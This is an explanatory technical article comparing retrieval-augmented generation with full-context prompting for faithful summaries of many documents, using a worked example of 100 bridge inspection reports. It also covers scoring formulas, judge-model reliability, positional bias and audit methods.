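# Retrieval-augmented generation and long-context prompting for faithful summaries of many documents

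## The task, the two methods and the errors they make

Large language models can write a single summary of many documents, such as a year of inspection reports or the research papers on one drug. There are two ways to give the model the documents. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program first selects passages from the documents, and the model reads only those passages. With full-context prompting, which many papers call long-context prompting, the model reads every document in one prompt. Models read text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word each, and every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once.

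A summary is faithful if the source documents support every claim in it, where a claim is a single checkable statement. Faithfulness depends only on the documents, so if an inspector misread a gauge and recorded the wrong reading, a faithful summary repeats that reading.

### How summarising differs from answering a question

*From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) defines the model's task as writing a summary of N documents that meets all K given conditions and that the documents support. A condition may fix the topic, length or style. The documents may contain different, repeated or conflicting information.

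A factual question usually needs much less source material than a summary. Somebody who wants to know the year a bridge opened needs only one passage that gives it, while a summary needs every point that bears on the request, wherever it appears. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) ran similarity search over 609 news articles for questions that each rested on two to four separate facts. The search found at least one of the needed passages far more reliably than it found all of them.

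Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, observes that the same fact recurs across sources, that sources disagree, and that the evidence for one statement often lies in several documents. In Guan's account, models that go straight from documents to summary silently drop the repeats, smooth over the disagreements and cite one document where they should cite several. A program that groups sentences by similarity can also mistake a conflict for a repeat, because phrases such as "30 killed" and "47 killed" are nearly identical. Guan's system therefore also tests whether each statement implies the other before it merges them.

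### The example of 100 reports

Suppose that bridge inspectors have written 100 reports of about 1,000 tokens each, which makes about 100,000 tokens, or 75,000 words. A city engineer asks for a summary of the findings on drainage, with the reports cited. The inspectors made seven points on that topic:

| Point | Reports that contain it |
|---|---|
| Leaves and silt block the roadside drains every autumn | 4, 17, 23, 52, 68, 91 |
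| Water leaks through worn deck joints onto the steel bearings | 9, 17, 35, 60, 77 |
| Drainpipes 75 mm wide overflow in heavy rain | 4, 28, 44, 71, 86 |
| Road salt in the run-off has corroded the pipe brackets | 12, 35, 49, 68, 94 |
| Standing water freezes on the footways | 6, 23, 57, 71, 88, 99 |
| Crews cannot reach the outlets above the railway without closing the line | 15, 44, 60, 82, 91 |
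| The drains need clearing twice a year, or, according to two inspectors, once | 9, 28, 52, 86 (twice); 12, 77 (once) |

That is 38 mentions in 23 reports. For this request the other 77 reports are distractors, documents that do not bear on it.

The bridges are invented, but the proportions follow a real test. In *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) used language models to generate ten sets of documents, each typically containing 100 documents of about 1,000 tokens. They planted an average of 6.75 points per topic, each in at least five documents. Because they knew which documents contained each point, they could list what a good summary should contain and which documents it should cite. Nobody has such a list for a real set of reports. The planted points also never contradict each other, as points in real reports can, so the last row of the table departs from their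 design.

Repetition makes a point easier to catch but harder to cite fully. Six reports mention that water freezes on the footways. A model can pick up the point from any one of them, but a full citation requires all six.

### One topic or the whole set

The engineer's request names a topic, so a search program has something to match. If the engineer instead wanted the main findings of all 100 reports, the program would have very little to match. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, use the question "What are the main themes in the dataset?" as their standard case. No passage usefully resembles that question, so ranking passages by similarity returns a more or less arbitrary handful. Edge and colleagues conclude that RAG in its usual form fails on such questions because they require summarisation, while a search step only finds things. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling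 Strategies* (2025) adds that cutting the documents into passages also loses the order of the passages.

Even with a perfect search, whole-set summaries would be hard for a second reason. Each set that Laban and colleagues built holds about nine topics and 62 points in all. The summaries they asked for, at 200 to 300 words, have room for only seven of those points. Someone has to decide which points matter, and two careful editors would decide differently. They would disagree much less about what a drainage summary should contain.

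A user who already knows the topics can split a whole-set request into a series of topic requests, but the summary will then omit any topic the user didn't list. Full-context prompting accepts either kind of request without changes.

### The steps of each method

A basic RAG system handles the bridge reports in five steps.

1. It splits each report into passages, often called chunks, which are the units it will index and retrieve. At 256 tokens a passage, the length that Banerjee and colleagues used, the 100 reports give about 400 passages.
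2. It indexes the passages. In the most common design, an embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system does this once, before anyone makes a request.
3. It searches. A program called the retriever turns the request into numbers in the same way and ranks the passages by how close they lie to it.
4. It reranks. A slower and more accurate program, the reranker, reorders the retriever's top results, and the system keeps the best of them, perhaps 20 out of 50.
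5. It puts those passages into a prompt together with the request and the report numbers, and the model writes the summary.

Some retrievers match words instead of meanings. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, recommend using both kinds together as a robust default, because word matching is safer for names and identifiers while embeddings can handle paraphrase. They also distinguish pipelines, in which the designer fixes the steps beforehand, from agents, in which the model decides as it works whether to search, what to search for, and how often.

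Twenty passages of 256 tokens come to about 5,000 tokens, a twentieth of the set, and the model can use only those passages to write the summary. If all six passages about ice on the footways rank too low to be included, the model cannot report the ice, however capable it is. Splitting the documents also usually removes the author, date and section heading, as Banerjee and colleagues point out, so a passage that begins "the same fault occurred here" may no longer show which fault occurred or where.

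Full-context prompting has fewer steps. A program labels each of the 100 reports ("Report 17"), joins them, adds the request and sends everything to the model, which writes the summary and cites reports by their labels. Some systems also number every line so that the model can cite a line instead of a document. The model receives all the relevant text. However, the reports must fit in the context window, and the model has to find 38 scattered mentions among 100,000 tokens by itself. Its accuracy can depend on where in the prompt those mentions appear.

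### Where the methods came from

RAG is the older of the two methods. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They wanted to make a language model's knowledge easier to update and its answers traceable to a source. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and trained a system that retrieved five or ten of them for each question. The generator, BART, read the question with one passage at a time, and the system combined the resulting predictions, giving more weight to passages that matched the question better. Most of today's systems instead put all the retrieved passages into one prompt. The researchers tested their system on answering questions, writing quiz clues and checking facts, but not on summarising a set of documents.

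Models at that time could not read a whole set of documents at once. According to Laban and colleagues, BART and T5 took inputs of 512 or 1,024 tokens, about one bridge report. Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculates that the longest context windows grew about thirtyfold a year from mid-2023. The early entries in its table, which runs to June 2025, include the standard GPT-4, with 8,000 tokens in June 2023. The longest window then rises to 100,000 tokens with Claude 2 a month later, 2 million with Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024 and 10 million with Llama 4 Scout in April 2025. Leading products have since settled at around 1 million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists 1 million, and Google's *Long context* guide gives 1 million or more for many Gemini models.

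This growth made two techniques for different situations into alternatives for the same task. Google's *What is a long context window?* promotes Gemini 1.5 Pro as able to summarise documents thousands of pages long, where earlier models managed dozens. Edge and colleagues describe RAG as ideal when the data exceed the context window. In June 2023, the 100 bridge reports were twelve times the size of GPT-4's window, so some form of selection was unavoidable, but they fill only about a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's. For a set of this size, the choice now depends on quality and cost. At OpenAI's list price of $10 per million input tokens, processing the full set with GPT-6 Astra costs about a dollar, and processing the 20 retrieved passages costs about five cents. The input price doubles for prompts above 272,000 tokens. Research has not settled which method gives better quality. *Is Progressive Disclosure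 All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which long context performed better where resources allowed and retrieval cost less, but it notes that the recent literature contradicts itself.

### Hallucinations, omissions and attribution errors

A hallucination is a claim that the source documents do not support. If the summary contains the sentence "Blocked drains closed two bridges in March" and no inspector recorded a closure, that sentence is a hallucination.

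An omission is a point that the summary should contain but does not. Six inspectors reported ice on the footways, so a drainage summary that does not mention ice has an omission.

An attribution error is a missing citation, or a citation to a source that does not support the claim. The sentence "Drainpipes 75 mm wide overflow in heavy rain (report 50)" correctly reports what five inspectors found, but report 50 deals only with paintwork.

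These errors vary independently, and a check for one can miss the others. A summary that covers only the blocked drains, the leaking joints and the narrow pipes, and cites the right reports for each, contains no hallucination or attribution error but omits more than half of the seven points. If a summary includes all seven points accurately but shuffles the report numbers, an engineer can't confirm any line from the reports it cites. In a milder case from Laban and colleagues' own test, one line of a summary fully covers a point about a study technique but cites two documents, only one of which contains the point, and leaves out four others that contain it. They therefore score coverage, the share of the expected points that a summary contains, separately from citations. Banerjee and colleagues score answers and cited lines both separately and jointly, because a model can reach a correct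 answer but cite irrelevant lines.

Conflicts between sources are hard to fit into these categories. "The drains need clearing twice a year (reports 9, 28, 52, 86)" would pass a check of claims and a check of citations, because every report it cites supports it. But in reports 12 and 77, two inspectors thought once was enough. The missing disagreement is best treated as an omission, and only someone who knows of those two reports will notice it.

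A citation that leads to a real passage doesn't prove that the passage supports the claim. Guan's system is built so that every sentence of a summary links to a specific passage in a source, but Guan notes that it guarantees only the link. The link will work even if the program extracted the claim incorrectly or merged two claims that differ slightly.

Even a true statement in a summary is a hallucination if no document in the set supports it, because the reader has nothing to check it against. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, evidently because the model had learned it in training. This is useful for question answering, but it can put unsupported claims in a summary.

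Not all researchers count hallucinations this way, and the difference can be large. Belem and colleagues count every line of a summary that matches no expected point as a hallucination, so an accurate sentence about paintwork in the drainage summary would count as one. Across five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, they found that up to 45% of the content was hallucinated in summaries of news articles and up to 75% in summaries of conversations. These figures don't measure how much the models invented, because when the researchers examined more than 700 lines by hand, most of the errors were off the topic, repetitive or too general to be useful. In a test that comes closer to measuring invention, they asked for summaries on topics that the documents never discussed and told the models to reply "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway up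 to 79% of the time, and GPT-4o up to 44%.

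## Scoring a summary before choosing a method

Reading the 75% figure from Belem and colleagues as a rate of invention makes the models look much worse than the evidence justifies. Comparisons of RAG with full-context prompting contain many figures that are similarly easy to misread. To use them, a reader needs to know what each score counts and how often the person or program doing the scoring is wrong.

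### The formulas

Most of the scores need a list of the expected points and a list of the documents that contain each one. Laban and colleagues had both for their planted points. Their scorer looks for each expected point in the summary and gives it 100 if a line covers it fully, 50 if a line covers it partly and 0 if no line does. It then compares the documents cited in that line with the ones that contain the point.

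| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Coverage | sum of the points' scores ÷ number of expected points |
| Source precision, for one point | right documents cited ÷ all documents cited |
| Source recall, for one point | right documents cited ÷ all right documents |
| F1, for one point | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) |
| Citation score | sum of the F1 scores ÷ number of points covered fully or partly |
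| Joint score | sum of (coverage × F1) over the expected points ÷ number of expected points |
| Share matching no expected point | lines that match no expected point ÷ all lines in the summary |
| Support rate | claims that their cited sources support ÷ all claims that need a citation |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number that stays close to the lower of the two. The support rate is the easiest score to measure on a real set of documents because it is the only one here that doesn't need a list of expected points.

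Laban and colleagues published a worked example, in which a model had to summarise what some students do about exam stress. The summary has three lines, and there are three expected points:

| Expected point | Right documents | Documents cited | Coverage | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A five-minute break after every 25 minutes of study | 8, 32, 79, 83, 95 | 79, 80 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 29 |
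| A meditation app, used for 15 minutes each morning | 11, 30, 46, 53, 79, 80 | 11, 46, 53, 54, 79 | 50 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Ten minutes of deep breathing before bed | 8, 32, 46, 53, 69, 91, 95 | none | 0 | – | – | – |

The scores for the whole summary are then:

- coverage = (100 + 50 + 0) ÷ 3 = 50
- citation score = (29 + 73) ÷ 2 = 51
- joint score = (100 × 0.29 + 50 × 0.73 + 0) ÷ 3 = 21.8

The joint score is lower than the other two because both kinds of failure reduce it. The citation score leaves out the breathing exercises, since the summary has no citations on them to grade, but the joint score counts them as zero and still divides by three. For the two points the summary covers, multiplying coverage by F1 gives a number no higher than either. The joint score can therefore never exceed coverage or the citation score. In this example it is also lower because the fully covered point has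 the worse citations. If every point had scored 50 for coverage and 51 for citations, the joint score would have been 25.5. Two people who wrote such summaries from the relevant documents averaged about 74 on both coverage and citations, but 56 on the joint score.

The third line of the summary, about keeping a structured schedule, matches none of the three expected points. It doesn't lower any of the three scores, because the scorer only checks whether the expected points are covered. Laban and colleagues reduced this problem by telling each model how many lines to write, so a useless line took the place of a useful one. Belem and colleagues let the models choose the length, so they also counted the share of lines that match no expected point, which would be one in three here. They checked both whether the summary line covers the expected point and whether the point covers the line, and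 kept the worse verdict. They counted partial matches as correct, which changed their results by less than 5% for news articles but by about 30% for conversations.

Coverage also depends on how specific the expected points are. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, Kumar (2026) had DeepSeek V4 models write disaster reports from social-media posts and scored them on 15 types of information that professional reports contain, such as casualties, damage and access. For Cyclone Idai, the best set of machine reports scored 0.827 and the professional reports 0.821, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But across three disasters, the machine reports contained 5% to 11% of the figures in the official reports of the same day, largely because the posts lacked them. A drainage summary could likewise cover pipes, ice and road salt but omit that the overflowing pipes are 75 mm wide.

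Older automatic scores cannot replace a list of points. In Kumar's test, ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences, had no useful relation to completeness. BERTScore, which compares meanings through embeddings, tended to fall as completeness rose.

### Two meanings of "citation recall"

Laban and colleagues use "citation recall" to mean the share of the right documents that a summary cites, but much of the literature uses the term for the support rate. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) gives a statement a citation recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages together fully support it, and 0 otherwise. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) likewise define citation recall as the fraction of claims that their cited sources support.

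Support rate and source recall can differ sharply. The line "Standing water freezes on the footways (report 6)" has a support rate of 100% because the cited report supports the claim. Its source recall is only one in six, or 17%, because it leaves out the five other reports of ice. Conversely, the line "Standing water freezes on the footways and has injured several pedestrians" could cite all six reports, for a source recall of 100%, but it would fail the support test because no inspector recorded an injury.

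Which one matters depends on the reader. An engineer who wants to confirm that ice forms needs one good citation, but an engineer deciding which bridges to grit needs all six.

"Citation precision" has more than one meaning too. For Laban and colleagues, it is the share of cited documents that contain the point. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* uses a looser rule, counting a citation as irrelevant only if the passage can't support the statement alone and the other citations support it just as well. *LongCite* (2024), which introduces a benchmark for answers with citations, accepts any cited snippet that supports at least part of the statement.

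Some scoring rules are easy to exploit. A model that cites all 100 reports after every line would get a perfect support rate on its faithful claims. Its source precision would be low, though. In the ice example, precision would be 6% and F1 would be 11%, despite perfect source recall. *LongCite* addresses this kind of overcitation by also measuring the average length of the cited text.

Linking sentences can also inflate the support rate. *LongCite* gives full marks to an uncited sentence that needs no citation, such as "In summary, the inspectors raised several concerns". If a summary has ten claims that need citations and the cited sources support six of them, the support rate is 60%. Adding five linking sentences with full marks would raise it to 73% without making the summary easier to check. Leaving such sentences out of the count avoids the problem.

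### How well people and judge models agree

Human scorers disagree too, which limits how closely any machine can match them. Laban and colleagues had four people judge whether 35 summaries covered 240 expected points, and their judgments correlated at 0.77 on average. Two professionals then labelled 200 summaries, which took 13 hours and cost $325, or about $1.63 a summary. GPT-4o's scores for the same summaries correlated with the human labels at 0.716 and cost $6.90, or about 3.5 cents a summary. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 0.751 for $15.10, while GPT-3.5 reached only 0.495. These models and prices are from 2024. A correlation can also hide a constant bias, since a judge model that marks every point slightly too high would correlate just as well.

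Checking claims takes people much longer than ticking points off a list. Hirsch and colleagues asked graduate students to decide whether each of 50 sentences was faithful to its inputs and properly cited, with six possible labels. Each judgment took about ten minutes, so one person would need about ten hours to check 60 claims, which would cost about $350 at the study's rate of $35 an hour. Their judge model, GPT-5 mini, matched the arbitrated human label 76% of the time. Because the sample was only 50 sentences, the true rate could be from about 62% to 87%.

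Because some labels match by luck, researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In Hirsch and colleagues' test, kappa was 0.62 between the judge model and the final human labels, and 0.71 between the two people who first labelled each sentence.

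Judge models agree better with people when they have only a short text to compare. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people and DeepSeek V4 Flash each assessed 70 medical claims against a quotation. The model agreed with one person on 91% of the claims and with the other on 89%, and the two people agreed with each other on 91%. The model was stricter in all 14 cases where it differed from a person. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) found a kappa of 0.82 between a legal expert and a judge model for individual citations in long Chinese research reports. It is therefore fairly safe to have a model check one claim against one cited passage.

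Partial support causes much of the remaining disagreement. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compares GPT-4o's labels with human ones for 45 systems' answers on 36 topics. The labels matched 56% of the time when people worked from scratch and 72% when they edited the model's labels. Part of that rise may come from people accepting the labels they were shown. When another person and another model, Llama 3.1, reviewed the disagreements, both agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the first person.

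Judge models differ in how well they match human labels, so testing one doesn't validate another. Kumar labelled 100 items without seeing the verdicts of four judge models. All four agreed with Kumar's labels at least 70% of the time, but only Gemini 3.7 Flash also had a kappa above 0.7.

### Small checkers and long documents

Many systems use small models trained only to judge whether a document supports a claim. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks these and larger models on 11 datasets of documents and claims labelled as supported or not. It scores them by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims a model accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

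*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the six best systems on the leaderboard averaged between 77.8% and 79.5% in mid-November 2026. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which their company sells, combines three models and also scored 79.5%. Progress has been slow. In early 2025, *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) reported 77.4% for a checker with 7 billion parameters, though on a different part of the data.

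A score near 80% sounds better than it is, because most claims in a decent summary are supported. On average, GauntletScore accepts 81.9% of supported claims and catches 77.2% of unsupported ones. Given 60 claims of which six are unsupported, a checker with those rates would catch about five of the six and wrongly flag about ten of the other 54. Only a third of its flags would be right, and it would put the error rate at 24% instead of 10%. If the two rates are known for similar documents, simple arithmetic corrects the estimate:

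true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here that is (24.0 − 18.1) ÷ (77.2 − 18.1), or 10%. The rates vary widely between datasets, so they have to be measured on hand-labelled claims of the same kind.

Checkers are also less accurate when they judge several sentences at once. On news summaries averaging about three sentences, the six leading systems scored 64% to 68%. GauntletScore reached 76%, partly by checking one sentence at a time, but still missed 24 of the 57 unsupported summaries.

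Checkers with nearly equal scores often flag different claims. Godbole and Jia compared GPT-4 Turbo with the 7-billion-parameter checker. On five of 14 datasets, both flagged fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. For summaries of media interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the error rate by 12 points and a small MiniCheck model overestimated it by 11, although the two had the same balanced accuracy. Errors of that size could easily hide a real difference between RAG and full-context prompting. When Godbole and Jia used GPT-4 Turbo to compare pairs of systems, it missed a real difference or reported a false one for 26% of the pairs, though it never got the direction of a real difference wrong.

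They also found two weaknesses that matter for summaries of many documents. First, checkers rely heavily on shared wording. In summaries that copied much of their text, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims, so they could well miss "57 mm" written in place of "75 mm". Second, checkers that cut long documents into pieces tend to reject claims that draw on several parts. They might reject the claim that inspectors disagree about how often to clear the drains, because no single bridge report supports it.

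The choice of checker can change a published error rate severalfold. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five checkers over the same cited answers, and the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Most of the difference came from strict checkers rejecting good citations. On 208 labelled examples, the most lenient checker accepted 90% of the supported claims and caught 54% of the unsupported ones, while the strictest accepted 25% and caught 97%. Changing the checker can evidently matter as much as changing the model, since Hobbs and Hinson cite rates from 6.5% to 19.2% for the newest models of four leading companies on one hallucination leaderboard in October 2026.

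Labelled examples can make an unreliable checker more useful. Goo and colleagues collect citations that people have marked as unsupported, sort them from the lowest checker score to the highest, and set the threshold at position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

where n is the number of examples and α is the share of unsupported citations that the user is prepared to miss. With 99 examples and a tolerance of 10%, k is 90. Flagging every citation that scores no higher than the 90th example will catch at least 90% of unsupported citations on average, as long as the new ones resemble the examples. The method doesn't limit false alarms.

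Checking a summary against a whole set is harder still. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can tell faithful summaries of novels from summaries with hallucinations, and its longest texts are about as long as the 100 bridge reports together. The table gives balanced accuracy:

| Model | 16,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 67% |
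| Qwen3-32B, trained for the task | 78% | 72% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59% | 58% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 50% | 31% |

Each figure for 100,000 tokens comes from 100 summaries, so even the best has a margin of error of about 7 or 8 points either way. MiniCheck-7B, a small checker, did no better than guessing at 16,000 tokens and worse than guessing at 100,000. Scores can fall below chance because *LongNovel* counts an unusable answer as wrong. At 100,000 tokens, a majority vote of three models did no better than DeepSeek V4 Flash alone. The models sometimes misread the novel, and sometimes marked a fair paraphrase or a missing minor detail as an error. Inspection reports state facts more plainly than novels do, so they may be easier to check.

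Splitting the summary into pieces and searching for passages that match each one helped GPT-5.2 slightly but cut the accuracy of the older DeepSeek V3 from 67% to 50% at 100,000 tokens. In that setup a summary passes only if every piece passes, so a checker that wrongly rejects 2% of faithful pieces will reject a third of faithful summaries that have 20 pieces. An audit should therefore count failed claims instead of passing or failing the summary as a whole.

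### An audit of a summary

The following audit needs no planted points. A person can do all of it, or can use a judge model for the second step after comparing the model's labels with their own on a few dozen claims. The person should label those claims before seeing the model's labels.

1. **Split the summary into claims.** "Drainpipes 75 mm wide overflow in heavy rain, and road salt has corroded the brackets" contains two claims. Leave out linking sentences.
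2. **Check each claim against its cited source.** Mark the support as full, partial or absent, and decide beforehand how to count partial support. This gives the support rate.
3. **Check each claim against the whole set.** If a claim failed the second step but another report supports it, it is an attribution error. If no report supports it, it is a hallucination. For claims that passed, look for reports that disagree, such as the two that recommend clearing the drains once a year. A search can miss evidence, so try several wordings before calling anything a hallucination.
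4. **List the omissions from a separate reading.** Someone who hasn't seen the summary should read the reports and write down specific points on the topic. Then compare the list with the summary.
5. **Ask about an absent topic.** As in Belem and colleagues' test, choose a related topic that the reports never discuss, such as earthquake damage, and let the model reply "No insights found". Use the whole set, because the models they tested became more likely to write a summary anyway as the number of documents grew.
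6. **Repeat with the documents shuffled.** Keep each report's number attached to it, and see which points and citations change. Also run the original order twice, since a model's output can vary even when the prompt doesn't.

The fourth step takes the most reading, but a random sample of the reports is often enough to find a point that several of them contain. If five of the 100 reports contain a point, a reader who picks 20 at random has a 68% chance of finding it, and one who picks 40 has a 93% chance. If only one report contains the point, a reader who picks 20 has just a 20% chance of finding it.

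### How much 60 claims can show

Suppose that the audit finds six errors in 60 claims. The observed error rate p is 10%, but another 60 claims from the same system might easily contain three errors or ten. The Wilson formula gives a 95% range for the true rate, where n is the number of claims and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With 6 errors in 60 claims (p = 0.10, n = 60), the range runs from about 5% to 20%. Even if none of the 60 claims had errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 5%. With 24 errors in 240 claims, the range narrows to between 7% and 14%, so checking four times as many claims roughly halves its width.

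The formula assumes that errors occur independently, but one misread report can make several claims in the same summary wrong. Drawing the 60 claims from several summaries is therefore better than taking them all from one. The range also doesn't account for the checker's mistakes.

Comparing two methods takes more claims. If RAG produced six errors in 60 claims and full-context prompting produced 12 in 60, the difference could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true error rates of 10% and 20%, an auditor would need about 200 claims from each method.

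## Putting every document in the prompt

Full-context prompting is the easier method to try first because it doesn't require building an index or tuning a search. The model may still overlook reports, mix them up or pad the summary with generalities, and a few choices in the prompt affect how often that happens.

### The procedure

For the 100 bridge reports and the request about drainage, the steps are as follows.

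1. Count the tokens with the tokenizer of the model that will read the reports, since models split text differently. Leave room for the labels, the request and the output. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a post on OpenAI's forum, gives that model's longest output as 128,000 tokens. Reserving all of that leaves about 920,000 for the input, far more than the reports need. Smaller windows fill up sooner. DeepSeek-V3.2 has a window of 128,000 tokens, but its reasoning mode can take up to 64,000 of them, as Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*. The 100 reports might then no longer fit.
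2. Label each report with a number, and add the bridge and the date if the text doesn't give them. A row of equals signs is the most common divider between documents, according to Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*. If the reports already have serial numbers, use those, so that the model doesn't have two sets of numbers to confuse.
3. Choose an order and keep a record of it. Date order suits a set in which later reports update earlier ones. Otherwise a random order is safer than, say, sorting by inspector, which could put all of one person's reports in the middle. If a few documents matter most, keep them out of the middle.
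4. Put the request after the last report. Repeating it before the first report costs a few dozen tokens.
5. Ask for the report numbers after every line, and ask for all the reports that contain the point. A model that has to give "sources" may well stop at one.
6. Tell the model what to reply if the reports contain nothing on the topic.

The finished prompt looks like this:

```
==== Report 1 | Mill Lane bridge | 3 March ====
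(text of the report)

==== Report 2 | Station Road bridge | 5 March ====
(text of the report)

(and so on to Report 100)

Using only the reports above, list the inspectors' findings
on drainage, one per line, with no introduction or conclusion.
After each line, give the numbers of all reports that contain
the finding. Where inspectors disagree, give each view with its
report numbers. If no report discusses drainage, reply only
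"No findings on this topic".
```

The advice to put the request last rests partly on an experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They gave nine models a long prompt with a school maths problem either at the end or in the middle of other text. Some models did far worse with the problem in the middle. When the researchers added a second copy of the problem at the end of an 8,000-token prompt, every model came within 4 points of its usual accuracy. The copy was less reliable at 64,000 tokens, where two of the four models they retested recovered fully and the other two stayed 10 and 12 points short.

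A maths problem contains its own data, so the second copy put both the question and the evidence at the end of the prompt. For a summary, only the request can move to the end. That should keep the model from losing track of the task, but it doesn't help the model use a report in position 50.

### Position in the prompt

Nelson Liu and colleagues named the best-known weakness of long prompts in *Lost in the Middle* (2023). They gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position in the prompt. Plotted against position, accuracy formed a U-shaped curve. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the document was in the middle, according to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026).

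The usual explanation is based on attention, the calculation that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. *The Cost of Context* (2026) attributes the U-shaped pattern to two opposing effects. In a language model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the opening of the prompt can influence every later token. Common ways of encoding position also weaken the link between tokens that are further apart, which favours the text just before the answer. Neither effect does much for the middle of the prompt. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) describes related work in which tokens at the two ends received far more attention than their content warranted.

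*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives the weak middle from the architecture alone, before any training. In its experiments, the dip deepened relative to the end of the prompt over the first 100 training steps. It remains an open question whether special training could remove the dip entirely. However, *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reports that some models favour the start of the prompt and others the end, rather than both, and that the pattern changes with the task and the length of the prompt.

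Wan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in summaries. They compared models including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral on six datasets of news articles, scientific papers and other long inputs. To measure faithfulness by position, they scored each sentence against the document that supported it best. Scoring the whole summary against each document would be misleading, because a summary with one perfectly faithful sentence about each of five documents would score only 20% against any of them. On three of the datasets, sentences about the middle documents were less faithful than sentences about the first and last ones. On another, faithfulness was highest for the first document.

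They also sorted documents by importance, judged by similarity to a reference summary, and placed the most important ones first, in the middle or last. The table gives faithfulness scores from MiniCheck, a small checker, for the three collections of separate documents.

| Documents | Important ones first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (MultiNews) | 83.5 | 81.0 | 83.1 |
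| Scientific papers (MultiXScience) | 75.6 | 73.5 | 75.6 |
| The 100-document sets of Laban and colleagues | 66.4 | 68.7 | 85.5 |

The two smaller collections had 100 examples each, so gaps of about 2 points could be chance, although both go in the same direction. The gap in the last row is less likely to be chance. With 100 documents in the prompt, the 2024 models wrote much more faithful summaries when the important documents came last. In their own test of document order, Laban and colleagues found that the favoured position differs between models.

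Adding documents one at a time gave similar results. On three datasets, the summaries became less faithful as the set grew, then more faithful again. Wan and colleagues suspect that beyond a certain length, the models concentrated on the most recently added documents. If so, the summaries may have become more faithful again by neglecting the earlier documents.

If a model overlooks reports in the middle of the prompt, the first sign in the bridge summary would probably be missing citations. Reports 6, 23, 57, 71, 88 and 99 all mention ice on the footways. A model that reads the ends of the prompt best can find the ice in report 6 or 99 and include it in the summary, but it may not cite reports 57 and 71. It could completely miss a finding that appears only in reports 48 to 53. Citations that cluster at low and high report numbers are therefore a warning sign. If the reports are shuffled and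 the citations still cluster at the start and end of the prompt, regardless of report number, position is the cause.

Wan and colleagues found that adding one sentence to the prompt, telling GPT-4o to focus on the top, middle or bottom documents, usually made the summary more faithful to those documents. Telling it to focus on the bottom documents improved faithfulness to the last document on four of five datasets. Three more elaborate methods mostly did worse than the plain prompt: merging separate summaries of each document, updating a running summary document by document, and combining summaries from every possible document order. The running summaries often contained nothing from the middle documents.

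Judge models are also sensitive to document order. When the researchers used GPT-4o to check news summaries, reordering the source documents changed its accuracy by up to 7.8 points. They recommend checking each summary sentence against one document at a time and keeping the best score, so that order has no effect.

### Length itself

Reordering documents cannot help if the prompt's length is itself the problem. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) designed tests to isolate the effect of length. They split short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming into the evidence and the question. They put the evidence at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and essays by the investor Paul Graham in between.

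To test whether the models could still locate the evidence, the researchers separately asked them to recite it word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B recited the evidence and question perfectly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2%.

The essays might have distracted the models, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces, but accuracy still fell. They then masked the filler so that the attention calculation skipped it. The models now used the same words as in the short version, and only the distance between the evidence and the question had changed.

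| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | With 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral 7B, no filler | With 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
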